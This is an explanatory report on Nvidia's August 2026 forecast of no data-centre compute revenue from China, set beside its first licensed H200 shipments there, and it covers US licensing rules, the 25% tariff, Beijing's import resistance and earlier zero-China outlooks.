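# Nvidia's August 2026 forecast of no data-centre chip revenue from China as H200 shipments began

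## What are H200 chips, data-centre revenue and a company outlook?

On 26 August 2026 the American chip designer Nvidia reported that it had shipped its first H200 chips to customers in China under licences from the US government, which restricts exports of advanced AI chips to that country. The shipments took place in the quarter that ended on 26 July and accounted for less than 1% of the company's data-centre revenue, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. In its results release of the same day, NVIDIA (2026) forecast revenue of $108.0 billion for the following quarter, assuming no data-centre compute revenue from China.

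### The H200 and its place among Nvidia's chips

The H200 is a graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Nvidia originally made GPUs to draw the images in video games. Neural networks depend on the same sort of arithmetic, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers, so they also run well on GPUs.

AI companies use GPUs to train models and to run them. Training means passing large amounts of data through a model and slightly adjusting its parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it behaves) after each batch. For a large model, this takes thousands of GPUs working together. Running the trained model, called inference, means computing an answer to a request without changing the parameters. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The H200 can be used for both training and inference.

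Nvidia's product page lists 141 gigabytes of fast HBM3e memory for each H200 and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, the rate at which the chip can read stored data. For inference, these two numbers can matter more than raw calculating speed. Llama 2 70B, a language model that Nvidia uses as a test case, has 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter it takes up 140 gigabytes, so it only just fits on one H200. The chip has to read all 140 gigabytes to produce a token, so a single user could get no more than about 34 tokens per second by this method, however fast the chip calculates. Operators get more tokens per second from the chip by serving many users in each pass, but each extra user's conversation also needs memory.

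The H100, an earlier chip of the same generation, has little more than half the H200's memory and about 70% of its bandwidth. In Nvidia's own comparison, the H200 ran Llama 2 70B 1.9 times as fast. Nvidia marks that figure as preliminary, and the H200 was processing 32 requests at a time against the H100's eight. Part of the gain presumably comes from the bigger batch, which the H200's extra memory makes room for. On GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that Nvidia spread over eight chips, the H200 was 1.6 times as fast. The H200 has a theoretical peak of about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and twice that on less precise 8-bit numbers.

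The H100, H200 and H20 all belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The H20 is easy to confuse with the H200 but is a much weaker chip. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with earlier US export rules for China (TheEnergyMag, *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales*, 2026).

Blackwell succeeded Hopper. In its 10-Q for the July quarter (the quarterly report that US-listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission), NVIDIA (2026) wrote that Blackwell still accounted for the majority of its system shipments. In August 2026, Nvidia began production shipments of the next generation, Vera Rubin, which combines a new GPU with a new general-purpose processor. The H200 was then two generations behind the company's newest product. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told analysts on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Vera Rubin would supply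 about 20% of data-centre revenue in the quarter then under way.

Kress also estimated that, for every gigawatt of data-centre capacity customers build, Nvidia could sell about $18 billion of equipment in the Hopper years, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. These figures are a poor guide to computing power, because Nvidia now sells more of what goes into a data centre than it used to. Kress said Vera Rubin's output per megawatt is 30 times that of Blackwell Ultra, the later version of Blackwell, though this is Nvidia's figure for its own product. The H200 is older than both.

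### How Nvidia divides its revenue

Nvidia breaks down the same revenue in several ways, and the labels are easy to confuse. Revenue for the July quarter totalled $96.2 billion. Of this, $89.0 billion was data-centre revenue, from chips, complete systems and networking equipment for data centres. The remaining $7.2 billion came from Edge Computing, Nvidia's category for PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots and cars.

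This division dates from May 2026, when NVIDIA (2026) also began to split data-centre revenue by type of customer. "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, which brought in $48.7 billion in the July quarter. "ACIE", short for AI clouds, industrial and enterprise, covers the rest and brought in $40.3 billion. The accounts also divide revenue into Compute & Networking ($88.3 billion) and Graphics ($7.9 billion). Compute & Networking overlaps with data-centre revenue but includes products for cars, and it must also leave out some data-centre sales because it is smaller than the data-centre total.

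The forecast for China uses an older way of dividing revenue, by type of product. In its annual report for fiscal 2024, NVIDIA (2024) described its compute products as supercomputing platforms and servers built around GPUs, along with their software and a cloud service. Its networking products were the adapters, cables and switches that connect those machines. An H200 counts as compute, and a switch that links H200 servers counts as networking.

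Nvidia reported revenue of $60.4 billion from data-centre compute and $14.8 billion from networking for the quarter to April 2026. Its revenue tables for the July quarter no longer separated the two. Kress said networking revenue had grown 18% from the previous quarter. If that rate applies to the $14.8 billion, networking came to about $17.5 billion and compute to about $71.5 billion, or four-fifths of data-centre revenue. Nvidia's forecast of no revenue from China covered only data-centre compute. The company made no such assumption about switches or gaming chips sold there.

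The 10-Q's table of revenue by region lists $7.9 billion for China, including Hong Kong, in the July quarter. Nvidia assigns revenue to a region by the location of the direct customer's headquarters, and it warns that the final customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. The licensed H200 shipments came to less than 1% of $89.0 billion, or less than $890 million. Most of the $7.9 billion must therefore have come from other products or from goods delivered outside China.

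China once accounted for a far larger share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Surging AI demand sees Nvidia full-year revenue hit $60.9 billion in 2023* put the share at around 19% in fiscal 2023, and Fortune (2024) reported that Nvidia had earlier put it at as much as a quarter. By February 2024, about sixteen months after the first US controls on advanced chips, Kress described it as a "mid-single-digit percentage".

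Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 covers most of 2026. Fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks instead of the usual 52, with the extra week in the fourth quarter.

| Quarter of fiscal 2027 | Dates | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 26 January to 26 April 2026 | 13 weeks |
| Second | 27 April to 26 July 2026 | 13 weeks |
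| Third | 27 July to 25 October 2026 | 13 weeks |
| Fourth | 26 October 2026 to 31 January 2027 | 14 weeks |

The first H200 shipments to China thus fall in the second quarter. Nvidia published its forecast for the third quarter on 26 August, when one-third of that quarter had already passed.

### What an outlook is

An outlook, or guidance, is a company's published forecast of its own results. Nvidia issues one for the next quarter each time it reports the last quarter's results. The August outlook included figures for revenue, gross margin and operating expenses, and an expected tax rate for the full year.

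Nvidia forecast revenue of $108.0 billion, "plus or minus 2%", a margin of $2.16 billion that gives a range of $105.84 billion to $110.16 billion. The company attaches no probability to such a range, and its results can land well outside it. In May it forecast $91.0 billion for the second quarter, again plus or minus 2%, so the top of the range was $92.8 billion. Actual revenue was $96.2 billion. H200 sales in China at the second quarter's level, under $890 million, would have been less than half of the $2.16 billion margin.

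The analysts at banks and research firms who advise investors follow a company's outlook most closely. They make their own estimates, which data companies combine into a consensus. S&P Global (2026) calculated that Nvidia's second-quarter revenue was 4.2% above the consensus, which implies a consensus of about $92.3 billion. That is higher than the $91.0 billion Nvidia had forecast and close to the top of its range. Analysts evidently started from the company's forecast and expected Nvidia to beat it.

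Customers and suppliers also plan around these forecasts. On the August call, Nvidia also forecast revenue growth of about 70% in fiscal 2028. Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley asked why it was now willing to look a full year ahead. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, answered that customers, shareholders and suppliers were all committing large resources and should work from the same information.

The outlook's other main figure, gross margin, is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold. Direct costs exclude research spending and most salaries. In the second quarter Nvidia had revenue of $96.2 billion and direct costs of $24.1 billion, which left $72.1 billion, or 75.0%. A sale is dilutive if it earns less than the company's average margin, because it lowers that average even if it makes a profit. Another $1 billion of sales that quarter at a 50% margin would have added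 $500 million to gross profit but lowered gross margin from 75.0% to 74.7%. Kress described the Hopper shipments of the time as dilutive. For the third quarter Nvidia forecast a gross margin of 74.0%, plus or minus half a percentage point.

To forecast revenue, a company has to assume a figure for every part of its business, including the parts it cannot predict. Nvidia assumed zero for data-centre compute in China. The "less than 1%" for the second quarter is instead a reported result, measured under accounting rules from sales that had already taken place. If Chinese customers bought H200s in the third quarter, the revenue would come on top of what Nvidia had assumed. The company would not have broken a commitment, since it describes its forward-looking statements as "not guarantees of future performance" and accepts no duty to update them except where the law requires it.

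The zero was a forecast, not a sales target or a decision to stop selling. Nvidia wrote in the 10-Q that it had been unable to sell all the H200s for which it held licences, which a company aiming for zero sales would be unlikely to say. A decision not to sell would have meant turning down orders or giving up the licences, and Nvidia announced neither on 26 August. The 10-Q also comments on who would bear the cost of a US tariff if Nvidia managed to sell more of the licensed chips in China.

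## What exactly did Nvidia say on 26 August 2026?

Nvidia discussed China that afternoon in a press release, a written commentary by Kress, the 10-Q and the call with analysts. Some of the differences in wording between them matter.

### The wording

The press release has one sentence on the subject. Right after its third-quarter revenue forecast, NVIDIA wrote that it "is not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China in its outlook". The release does not mention the H200 shipments, even among its 30 or so highlights of the quarter.

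In her commentary for NVIDIA, Kress repeated the forecast and said that shipments to China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue. She called the chips "Data Center Hopper products" and did not name the H200. That term could include other chips of the same generation, such as the H20, but the H200's share would still be below 1%.

Kress discussed China in three sentences on Nvidia's call. She said that in the second quarter the company had shipped H200s under US licences to "customers based in China", and that these were worth less than 1% of data-centre revenue. She added that current Hopper shipments were lowering the company's gross margin, and that there was "no China data center compute revenue in our forward outlook" because of "ongoing geopolitical uncertainty". None of the eight analysts who then asked questions asked about China, so Kress did not have to define her terms.

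Nvidia's 10-Q has the most detail. Since February 2026 the US government had granted licences for "small amounts" of H200s to particular customers in China, and Nvidia had shipped "a fraction" of what the licences allowed. The company did not disclose either number, so the filing doesn't show how many licensed chips remained unsold. Before these shipments, Nvidia had taken a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200 stock and purchase commitments. It also had to bring each chip into the United States for inspection and pay a 25% import tariff, and it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers.

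In the filing, Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre compute market at the end of July, although it had sold H200s there that quarter. It had explained in the preceding sentence that it could not offer "a competitive product for wide distribution" in China that both governments would approve. A few licensed sales to selected customers are compatible with that description.

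### The quarter that had ended and the quarter ahead

The "less than 1%" and the zero belong to different quarters, and only one of them is a result.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | 27 April to 26 July 2026 | 27 July to 25 October 2026 |
| Status on 26 August | Finished, results reported | One-third over, forecast only |
| Total revenue | $96.2 billion | $105.8 billion to $110.2 billion |
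| China | Hopper shipments of less than $890 million | No data-centre compute revenue assumed |

The $890 million is an upper limit, and Nvidia gave no lower one. Its statement is consistent with H200 shipments to China making up 0.9% of data-centre revenue, or about $800 million, but also with 0.1%, or about $90 million. Data-centre revenue averaged $978 million a day over the 91-day quarter, so the H200s sold in China brought in less than an average day's revenue.

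The ceiling also limits how much the H200s can have lowered gross margin. If Nvidia sold $890 million of them at cost, its gross margin without those sales would have been 75.7% instead of 75.0%. The real effect was probably smaller, unless Nvidia sold the chips for less than they cost.

The midpoint of Nvidia's third-quarter revenue forecast is $108.0 billion, $11.8 billion (12%) more than second-quarter revenue. That increase is at least 13 times the value of all the Hopper chips Nvidia had just shipped to China. At the bottom of the forecast range, revenue would still grow by 10%. Kress expected most of the growth to come from ACIE rather than hyperscale customers.

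The two quarters are easy to confuse. The headline of TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) implies that the forecast of zero revenue covers the chips already delivered, and it omits the word "compute". The article distinguishes the two quarters but gives the forecast rise as "roughly a fifth" when it is 12%.

### What the zero does not mean

Nvidia measured the shipments as a share of revenue, which means it sold the chips rather than giving them away.

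Nvidia did not announce that sales would stop. Kress spoke of "current" Hopper shipments in the present tense, a month into the third quarter. She may have meant only second-quarter shipments, but she did not say they had ended. The company did not disclose whether it had shipped any H200s between 27 July and 26 August.

It is harder to tell whether Nvidia expected to ship none. Nvidia said it was "not assuming any" revenue, but a company can leave out of its forecast sales that it thinks possible or even likely. Shipments and revenue can also fall in different quarters, because a company records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods. A chip that left the warehouse in late October could count towards the fourth quarter. Still, the 10-Q contains little to suggest that Nvidia expected large orders. Nvidia wrote that demand for the H200 had diminished and that the Chinese government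 had restricted sales. The safest reading is that Nvidia expected few sales and included none in its forecast.

It is also unclear whether the assumption applies beyond the third quarter. The press release and the commentary list it among forecasts for that quarter. On the call, Kress used the broader phrase "forward outlook" after forecasting revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028 and before turning to the third quarter. Her words could mean that the fiscal 2028 figure also leaves out Chinese data-centre compute, but she did not say so.

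### What counts as compute

Nvidia's forecast of zero revenue from China covers all data-centre chips, including the H200. A year earlier, Nvidia (2025) had left only H20 shipments to China out of its outlook. The 2026 forecast is also broader than the second-quarter figure of "less than 1%", which counts only Hopper chips. Nvidia did not disclose its total data-centre compute revenue from China for that quarter.

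Networking equipment falls outside the category, so the forecast could include some networking sales to China. Nvidia warned in the 10-Q that the US government might also impose export controls on its networking products, which suggests that it could still sell at least some of them in China without a licence. It also warned that the limits on its GPUs could reduce demand for the networking products used in the same servers. It gave no figure for past or expected networking sales in China.

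Vera, the general-purpose processor (CPU) in Vera Rubin systems, is a harder case. Nvidia also sells it on its own and has reportedly offered it to Chinese clients. On the August call, Kress named Oracle's cloud business, SpaceXAI and Amazon's AWS as early recipients, but she did not name any Chinese company. Grace, the CPU before Vera, had brought in more than $5 billion over the previous twelve months, and Kress tentatively expected CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028.

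Nvidia did not say whether a Vera CPU sold on its own counts as data-centre compute. Its fiscal 2024 annual report described compute products mainly as systems built around GPUs, which, read strictly, might exclude a separate CPU. But in the April quarter, compute and networking together made up all data-centre revenue, and a server processor is plainly not networking. The forecast of zero data-centre compute revenue from China therefore most likely covered Vera as well.

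Gaming and workstation GPUs, which Nvidia could still ship to China according to the 10-Q, fall outside the zero.

### What counts as China

Nvidia worded its references to China differently on the same day. In her commentary, Kress wrote of shipments "to China", which suggests the place of delivery. On the call, she spoke of customers "based in China", which suggests the buyer's location. The outlook uses only the phrase "from China".

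These all give the same answer for an H200 delivered to a Chinese company in Shanghai, but not for one that a Chinese company buys for a data centre in, say, Malaysia. Nvidia explained in the 10-Q that the US export licence requirement depends on the buyer as well as the destination, and applies to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. A direct sale of advanced GPUs to the Malaysian site would therefore need a licence. Nvidia did not specify whether its outlook would count the revenue as coming "from China".

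Chinese companies can also rent computing power from a foreign cloud provider. Nvidia sells the chips to the provider and may not know who will rent them. In its 10-Q, Nvidia mentioned a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that could prohibit cloud services to companies with a Chinese parent, so such rentals were evidently not generally banned at the time. Nvidia's forecast of no revenue from China almost certainly doesn't count sales of these chips as Chinese revenue. Otherwise Nvidia would have had to estimate how much business its customers did with Chinese companies and subtract it from its own forecast.

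The 10-Q's revenue table uses yet another rule, assigning revenue by where the direct customer is headquartered. It shows revenue from China and Hong Kong rising from $4.55 billion in the first quarter to $7.88 billion in the second. The Hopper shipments can explain at most about a quarter of that $3.33 billion increase. Edge Computing cannot account for the whole $7.88 billion, because Nvidia's worldwide Edge Computing revenue was only $7.2 billion. Customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong must therefore have bought at least $680 million of data-centre products, and probably much more, since Nvidia also sells gaming chips and workstations to companies based elsewhere.

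Some of those products may have been networking equipment. Others may have been computing systems that a distributor or manufacturer in Hong Kong bought for customers in other countries. If the outlook counted sales from China the same way as the table, Nvidia was assuming that all such computing sales would stop within a quarter, and nothing in its statements suggests that. Nvidia more likely used "China" in the outlook to mean computing equipment for the Chinese market, though it did not put this in writing. The table is therefore a poor test of the forecast, because it could show billions of dollars from China in the third quarter even if Nvidia sold no data-centre processors there.

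## How did H200 chips come to be licensed and delivered to China?

H200 chips needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments to reach Chinese data centres. The US government announced in December 2025 that it would allow the exports, and granted the first licence two months later. The Chinese government delayed imports until the summer of 2026.

### The US decision and the licence rule

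On 8 December 2025, the US president, Donald Trump, announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers in China, and other Countries". Trump (2025) added that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had responded positively and that 25% would go to the United States, but did not say what the 25% would be a share of. Four months earlier, the US government had asked for 15% of H20 sales. Albergotti (2025), in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, called the payment a surcharge and reported that other US chipmakers could also take part.

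The social media post did not change export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau that issues export licences, still reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would normally refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026 and introduced case-by-case review for chips below two technical limits.

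One limit is a score of 21,000 for "total processing performance", which combines the number of operations a chip can do per second with the length of the numbers it works on. The other is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, above the H200's 4,800. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. A chip also had to be already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

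Case-by-case review does not guarantee a licence. To get even that far, an exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- exports to China will not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users;
- its total exports of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it has shipped for use in the United States;
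- the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no barred party will have remote access to them;
- the buyer screens its own customers and keeps the chips physically secure;
- an independent US laboratory will check every shipment before it leaves the country, though the laboratory may test a sample instead of every chip.

BIS measures the 50% limit in processing performance. Since every H200 has the same performance, Nvidia can ship at most one to China for every two sold in the United States. The count runs from the chip's launch to the date of the application. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, so it could count well over a year of American sales, far more than a company with a newer chip could.

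The conditions also cover Chinese cloud companies that rent out their H200s. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and several other countries, including Russia and Iran. A cloud company needs BIS's approval to give the weights (learned parameters) of a model trained on the chips to any user not listed in the licence application.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the change in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). He argued that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". In Daily Sabah's *US reportedly clears sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese firms*, a Reuters report from May, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank,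 objected that more chips for China would mean fewer for US companies and a smaller American lead in AI. The supply conditions address the worry about US companies' access to chips, if BIS enforces them. The 50% limit restricts how far H200 exports can narrow the American lead, but they would still narrow it.

Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, raised a different objection in a letter reproduced in *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). He argued that selling to any private company in China was a serious risk because of the control the Communist Party and the army have over such companies. If he is right, a private buyer's assurance that its chips will stay out of military hands offers little protection.

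### How the government collects 25%

The BIS rule does not mention a payment. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government charges a duty when the chips enter the United States instead of charging Nvidia when they leave for China.

Trump imposed that duty on 14 January in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*. The proclamation set a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips from 15 January, the day the BIS rule took effect. It exempted chips for US data centres, repairs, research, startups and the public sector, along with most other domestic uses. The tariff therefore falls on imports "not intended for use in the United States", according to the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The proclamation's main text does not name China, but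 H200s that enter the US only for testing before going to China fit that description.

A company that imports goods and later exports them can normally reclaim most of the duty, a refund known as drawback. The proclamation rules this out, so Nvidia cannot recover most of the 25% duty when the chips leave for China.

Nvidia also can't avoid the tariff by sending chips straight to China from Taiwan, where its manufacturer TSMC is based. BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and shipments from Taiwan still face the presumption of denial. The laboratory tests must also take place inside US customs territory. Any chip that meets the licence conditions has therefore entered the United States, and Nvidia owes the duty on it.

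The payment is legally a quarter of the value of the imported goods, though press reports often describe it as a quarter of Nvidia's revenue from each sale. The two amounts differ if Nvidia declares a lower value at customs than the Chinese customer pays. Nvidia has not published the value it declares for an H200.

### Beijing's resistance

The first reports of Chinese resistance came before the US rule was out. In early January, the technology news site The Information reported that Chinese officials had asked some companies to halt their H200 orders. *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026) reported that an order to buy Chinese AI chips was expected to follow. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026), the government was reviewing the conditions for imports because it did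 not want to undermine its own chip industry.

Beijing's position hardened in the week BIS published its rule. Chinese customs officials told customs agents that H200s could not enter the country, according to Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia's H200 imports, sources say* (2026) quotes a person briefed on the matter who called the instruction "basically a ban for now". Officials reportedly told some technology companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as research with universities.

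The authorities gave no reasons for these instructions and did not say whether the ban was formal or temporary. Accounts of their motives come mostly from unnamed sources and from US officials. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told a Senate hearing on 22 April that the Chinese government had not let companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in domestic industry. Lutnick had an interest in blaming Beijing for the delay, but Daily Sabah also cited a source in May who described pressure in Beijing to block or closely vet the orders. Chinese officials feared that imports would weaken efforts to develop domestic AI chips. Domestic chips still lagged behind Nvidia's, though Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek were increasingly advertising that they used them, particularly Huawei's.

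Chinese officials were also reportedly worried that someone might tamper with the chips while they were in the United States, or that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities. Routing the chips through the United States, which allowed Washington to collect its 25%, therefore made them harder for Beijing to accept. China's cabinet, the State Council, had recently issued two regulations on supply-chain security, which prompted a government-wide search for dependence on foreign technology.

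Chinese companies wanted the chips, at least in January, when Alibaba and ByteDance were each reportedly ready to order more than 200,000. Reuters reported that month that China had agreed to import several hundred thousand, with three unnamed internet companies first in line, according to Engadget's May article *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. None had been delivered by May.

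China was only partly responsible for the delay. In early February, Nvidia was still negotiating its licence terms with the US government. The government had been willing for about two weeks to let ByteDance buy H200s, but Nvidia had not accepted the customer-screening requirement as drafted, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). The US government granted the first licence later that month, but Nvidia wrote in its annual report that it did not yet know whether China would allow any imports.

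By 14 May, according to Daily Sabah, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips from Nvidia or through approved distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. A week later, MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) put the number at more than ten and reported that Beijing had still not formally approved imports.

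As of 14 May, none of the companies had received a chip. One source said they had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, partly because of a change on the American side that the source could not identify. Huang was in Beijing that week, a last-minute addition to Trump's trip to meet Xi. Nvidia had once held about 95% of China's market for advanced chips, but Huang said its share of the market for AI accelerators there had fallen effectively to zero.

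### Production stops and restarts

Nvidia had hoped to start much earlier. The American Bazaar reported that it had told Chinese customers it aimed to begin shipping before the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February, and that it planned to fill the first orders with 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from existing stock. It would then add production capacity and open orders for that capacity in the second quarter of 2026. But on 24 February, after the holiday, a Commerce Department official, David Peters, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

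On 5 March the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped producing H200s for China and moved the capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin, citing two people with knowledge of the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither Nvidia nor TSMC immediately responded to its questions. Asia Times wrote that Nvidia had reportedly decided it could not stay in regulatory limbo between the US and Chinese governments. Continuing production risked leaving it with chips that its Chinese customers could not import.

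The halt was short. On 17 March, Huang told reporters at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference, that the company had licences for "many customers in China" and was "restarting our manufacturing". The restart followed purchase orders from Chinese customers. Huang acknowledged that the outlook had changed over the previous couple of weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). His use of "restarting" also supports the Financial Times report that production had stopped.

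Huang also said that both governments had given the necessary approvals, according to the letter from Senator Chris Coons's office. Five weeks later, Lutnick testified that Beijing had not allowed the sales. On 5 May, Coons asked Lutnick to explain the contradiction and say how many chips had been licensed and shipped. Huang and Lutnick may both have been right when they spoke, if Chinese officials approved some orders in March and then did not let the chips in. The reported agreement in January to import several hundred thousand H200s had also not led to any imports by the spring.

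By August, Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, most of them built for Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. This estimate, which also comes from the Financial Times, is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200s. The charge works out to $800 per chip, surely far less than an H200 costs to make. Either the estimate is too high or Nvidia expected to sell most of the stock somewhere. The H200 was not designed for China, so Nvidia could offer unsold chips to customers in other countries.

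### The first deliveries

Kessler gave the first official confirmation that H200s had gone to China on 14 July. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far and that the number shipped was "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. The Commerce Department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 licence applications and their status.

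Legis1, a service that follows Congress, valued the approved H200 licences at roughly $10 billion but did not explain where the figure came from. If ten companies could each buy 75,000 chips, or 750,000 in all, that would be about $13,300 a chip. An H200 normally sells for much more, so some of the licences were probably for fewer than 75,000 chips. The figure also seems inconsistent with Nvidia's description of the licensed quantities as "small amounts". If the $10 billion figure is right, the H200s that Nvidia shipped in the second quarter were worth less than 9% of what the US government had approved.

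On the day of the hearing, Reuters' *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips, documents show* added a subsidiary of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and the server maker Maginfra to the list of buyers. A subsidiary of the cloud company Kingsoft had permission to use some rival chips from AMD. Some Chinese cloud companies had begun telling partners and clients that they might soon be able to get H200s, a sign that Beijing was making progress with its import reviews.

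In mid-August, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners told Chinese customers that they could order products with H200s again. Each purchase needed approval from both the US government and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency.

On 18 August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, and the internet company Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s "in recent weeks". The newspaper again relied on two unnamed people. A few other Chinese technology companies could soon get similar shipments, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The US government had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, so ByteDance and Tencent had received about a tenth of their allowances. The limit reported in May was 75,000. The US government may have raised it since, or one set of sources may have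 been wrong.

Beijing wanted the companies to keep the H200s outside mainland China. Regulators told them they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. US export controls treat Hong Kong the same as mainland China, so the chips would still need a licence. The arrangement gave Chinese companies some access to Nvidia's hardware while reserving most demand from mainland data centres for Chinese chipmakers.

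Hong Kong has too few data centres for large numbers of H200s, and there are worries about its electricity supply, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報) article *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*. An H200 can draw up to 700 watts. If ByteDance bought the remaining 90,000 chips in its allowance and put them all in Hong Kong, they could draw 63 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. Several companies doing the same would need hundreds of megawatts. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that they hoped Beijing would gradually relax the restriction.

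### Which deliveries fell in the second quarter?

Five days before Nvidia's second quarter began, Lutnick testified that no H200s had gone to China, and Reuters' sources knew of no deliveries as of 14 May. On 14 July, Kessler confirmed the first shipments. If all three accounts are right, those shipments took place between mid-May and mid-July, all within the second quarter. Some may have gone to Hong Kong rather than the mainland.

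The delivery dates of the 20,000 chips for ByteDance and Tencent are less certain. The Financial Times report appeared 23 days after the second quarter ended on 26 July, so "recent weeks" could mean before or after the quarter's end. Kessler's "very few" suggests that most of the 20,000 had not left the United States by 14 July, though an official might also describe 20,000 chips as "very few" when several hundred thousand had been licensed. If most left after 14 July, they could have arrived in the last twelve days of the second quarter or the first three weeks of the third. *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, mentions these deliveries alongside Kress's figure of less than 1%, but nothing in either report establishes that the deliveries and the figure refer to the same chips.

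Nvidia's revenue does not show whether all 20,000 chips were sold in the second quarter. They could have been, since the total would stay under the $890 million ceiling unless the average price was above $44,500. At $25,000 a chip, for example, they would have brought in $500 million, or about 0.6% of data-centre revenue.

Sales through distributors make the timing of the revenue even less clear. If Nvidia sold chips to Lenovo in July and Lenovo delivered them to a customer in August, Nvidia could have recorded the revenue in the second quarter. Revenue from chips that Nvidia sold directly and delivered after 26 July would count towards the third quarter. In that case, Nvidia already had some data-centre compute revenue from China when it published its forecast of none on 26 August.

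## Had Nvidia forecast zero from China before?

Nvidia's August 2026 forecast was its fourth in a row to include no data-centre compute revenue from China. Its August 2025 forecast had left out sales of the H20, the chip it designed for the Chinese market. The practice began after the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025.

The table covers the five outlooks before August 2026. The last column gives the sales that Nvidia later reported.

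| Results date | AI chips Nvidia could legally sell to China | What the outlook assumed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 May 2025 | H20s only with a licence, which no customer had | A loss of about $8 billion in H20 revenue | No H20 sales to China |
| 27 August 2025 | H20s, to a few licensed customers | No H20 shipments to China | About $50 million of H20 sales |
| 19 November 2025 | H20s, under the August licences | No data-centre compute revenue from China | Roughly $10 million of H20 sales |
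| 25 February 2026 | Small amounts of H200s, to specific customers | No data-centre compute revenue from China | No H200 sales |
| 20 May 2026 | H200s, to about ten companies | No data-centre compute revenue from China | First H200 sales, under $890 million |

### The H20 restriction of April 2025

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, where it had sold the chip for more than a year with the Biden administration's approval. The rule gave Nvidia no grace period to sell the chips it had already made, Kress said that May on NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

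Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter, about 12% of its data-centre revenue, but was unable to ship another $2.5 billion (NVIDIA, 2025). It took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus H20 stock and purchase commitments, about eleven times the later charge for surplus H200s. Without the H20 charge, its adjusted gross margin for the quarter would have been 71.3% instead of 61.0%. According to *Nvidia is nixing China from its financial forecasts* (Rogelberg, 2025), the company had first expected to lose $5.5 billion but managed to reuse some of the materials.

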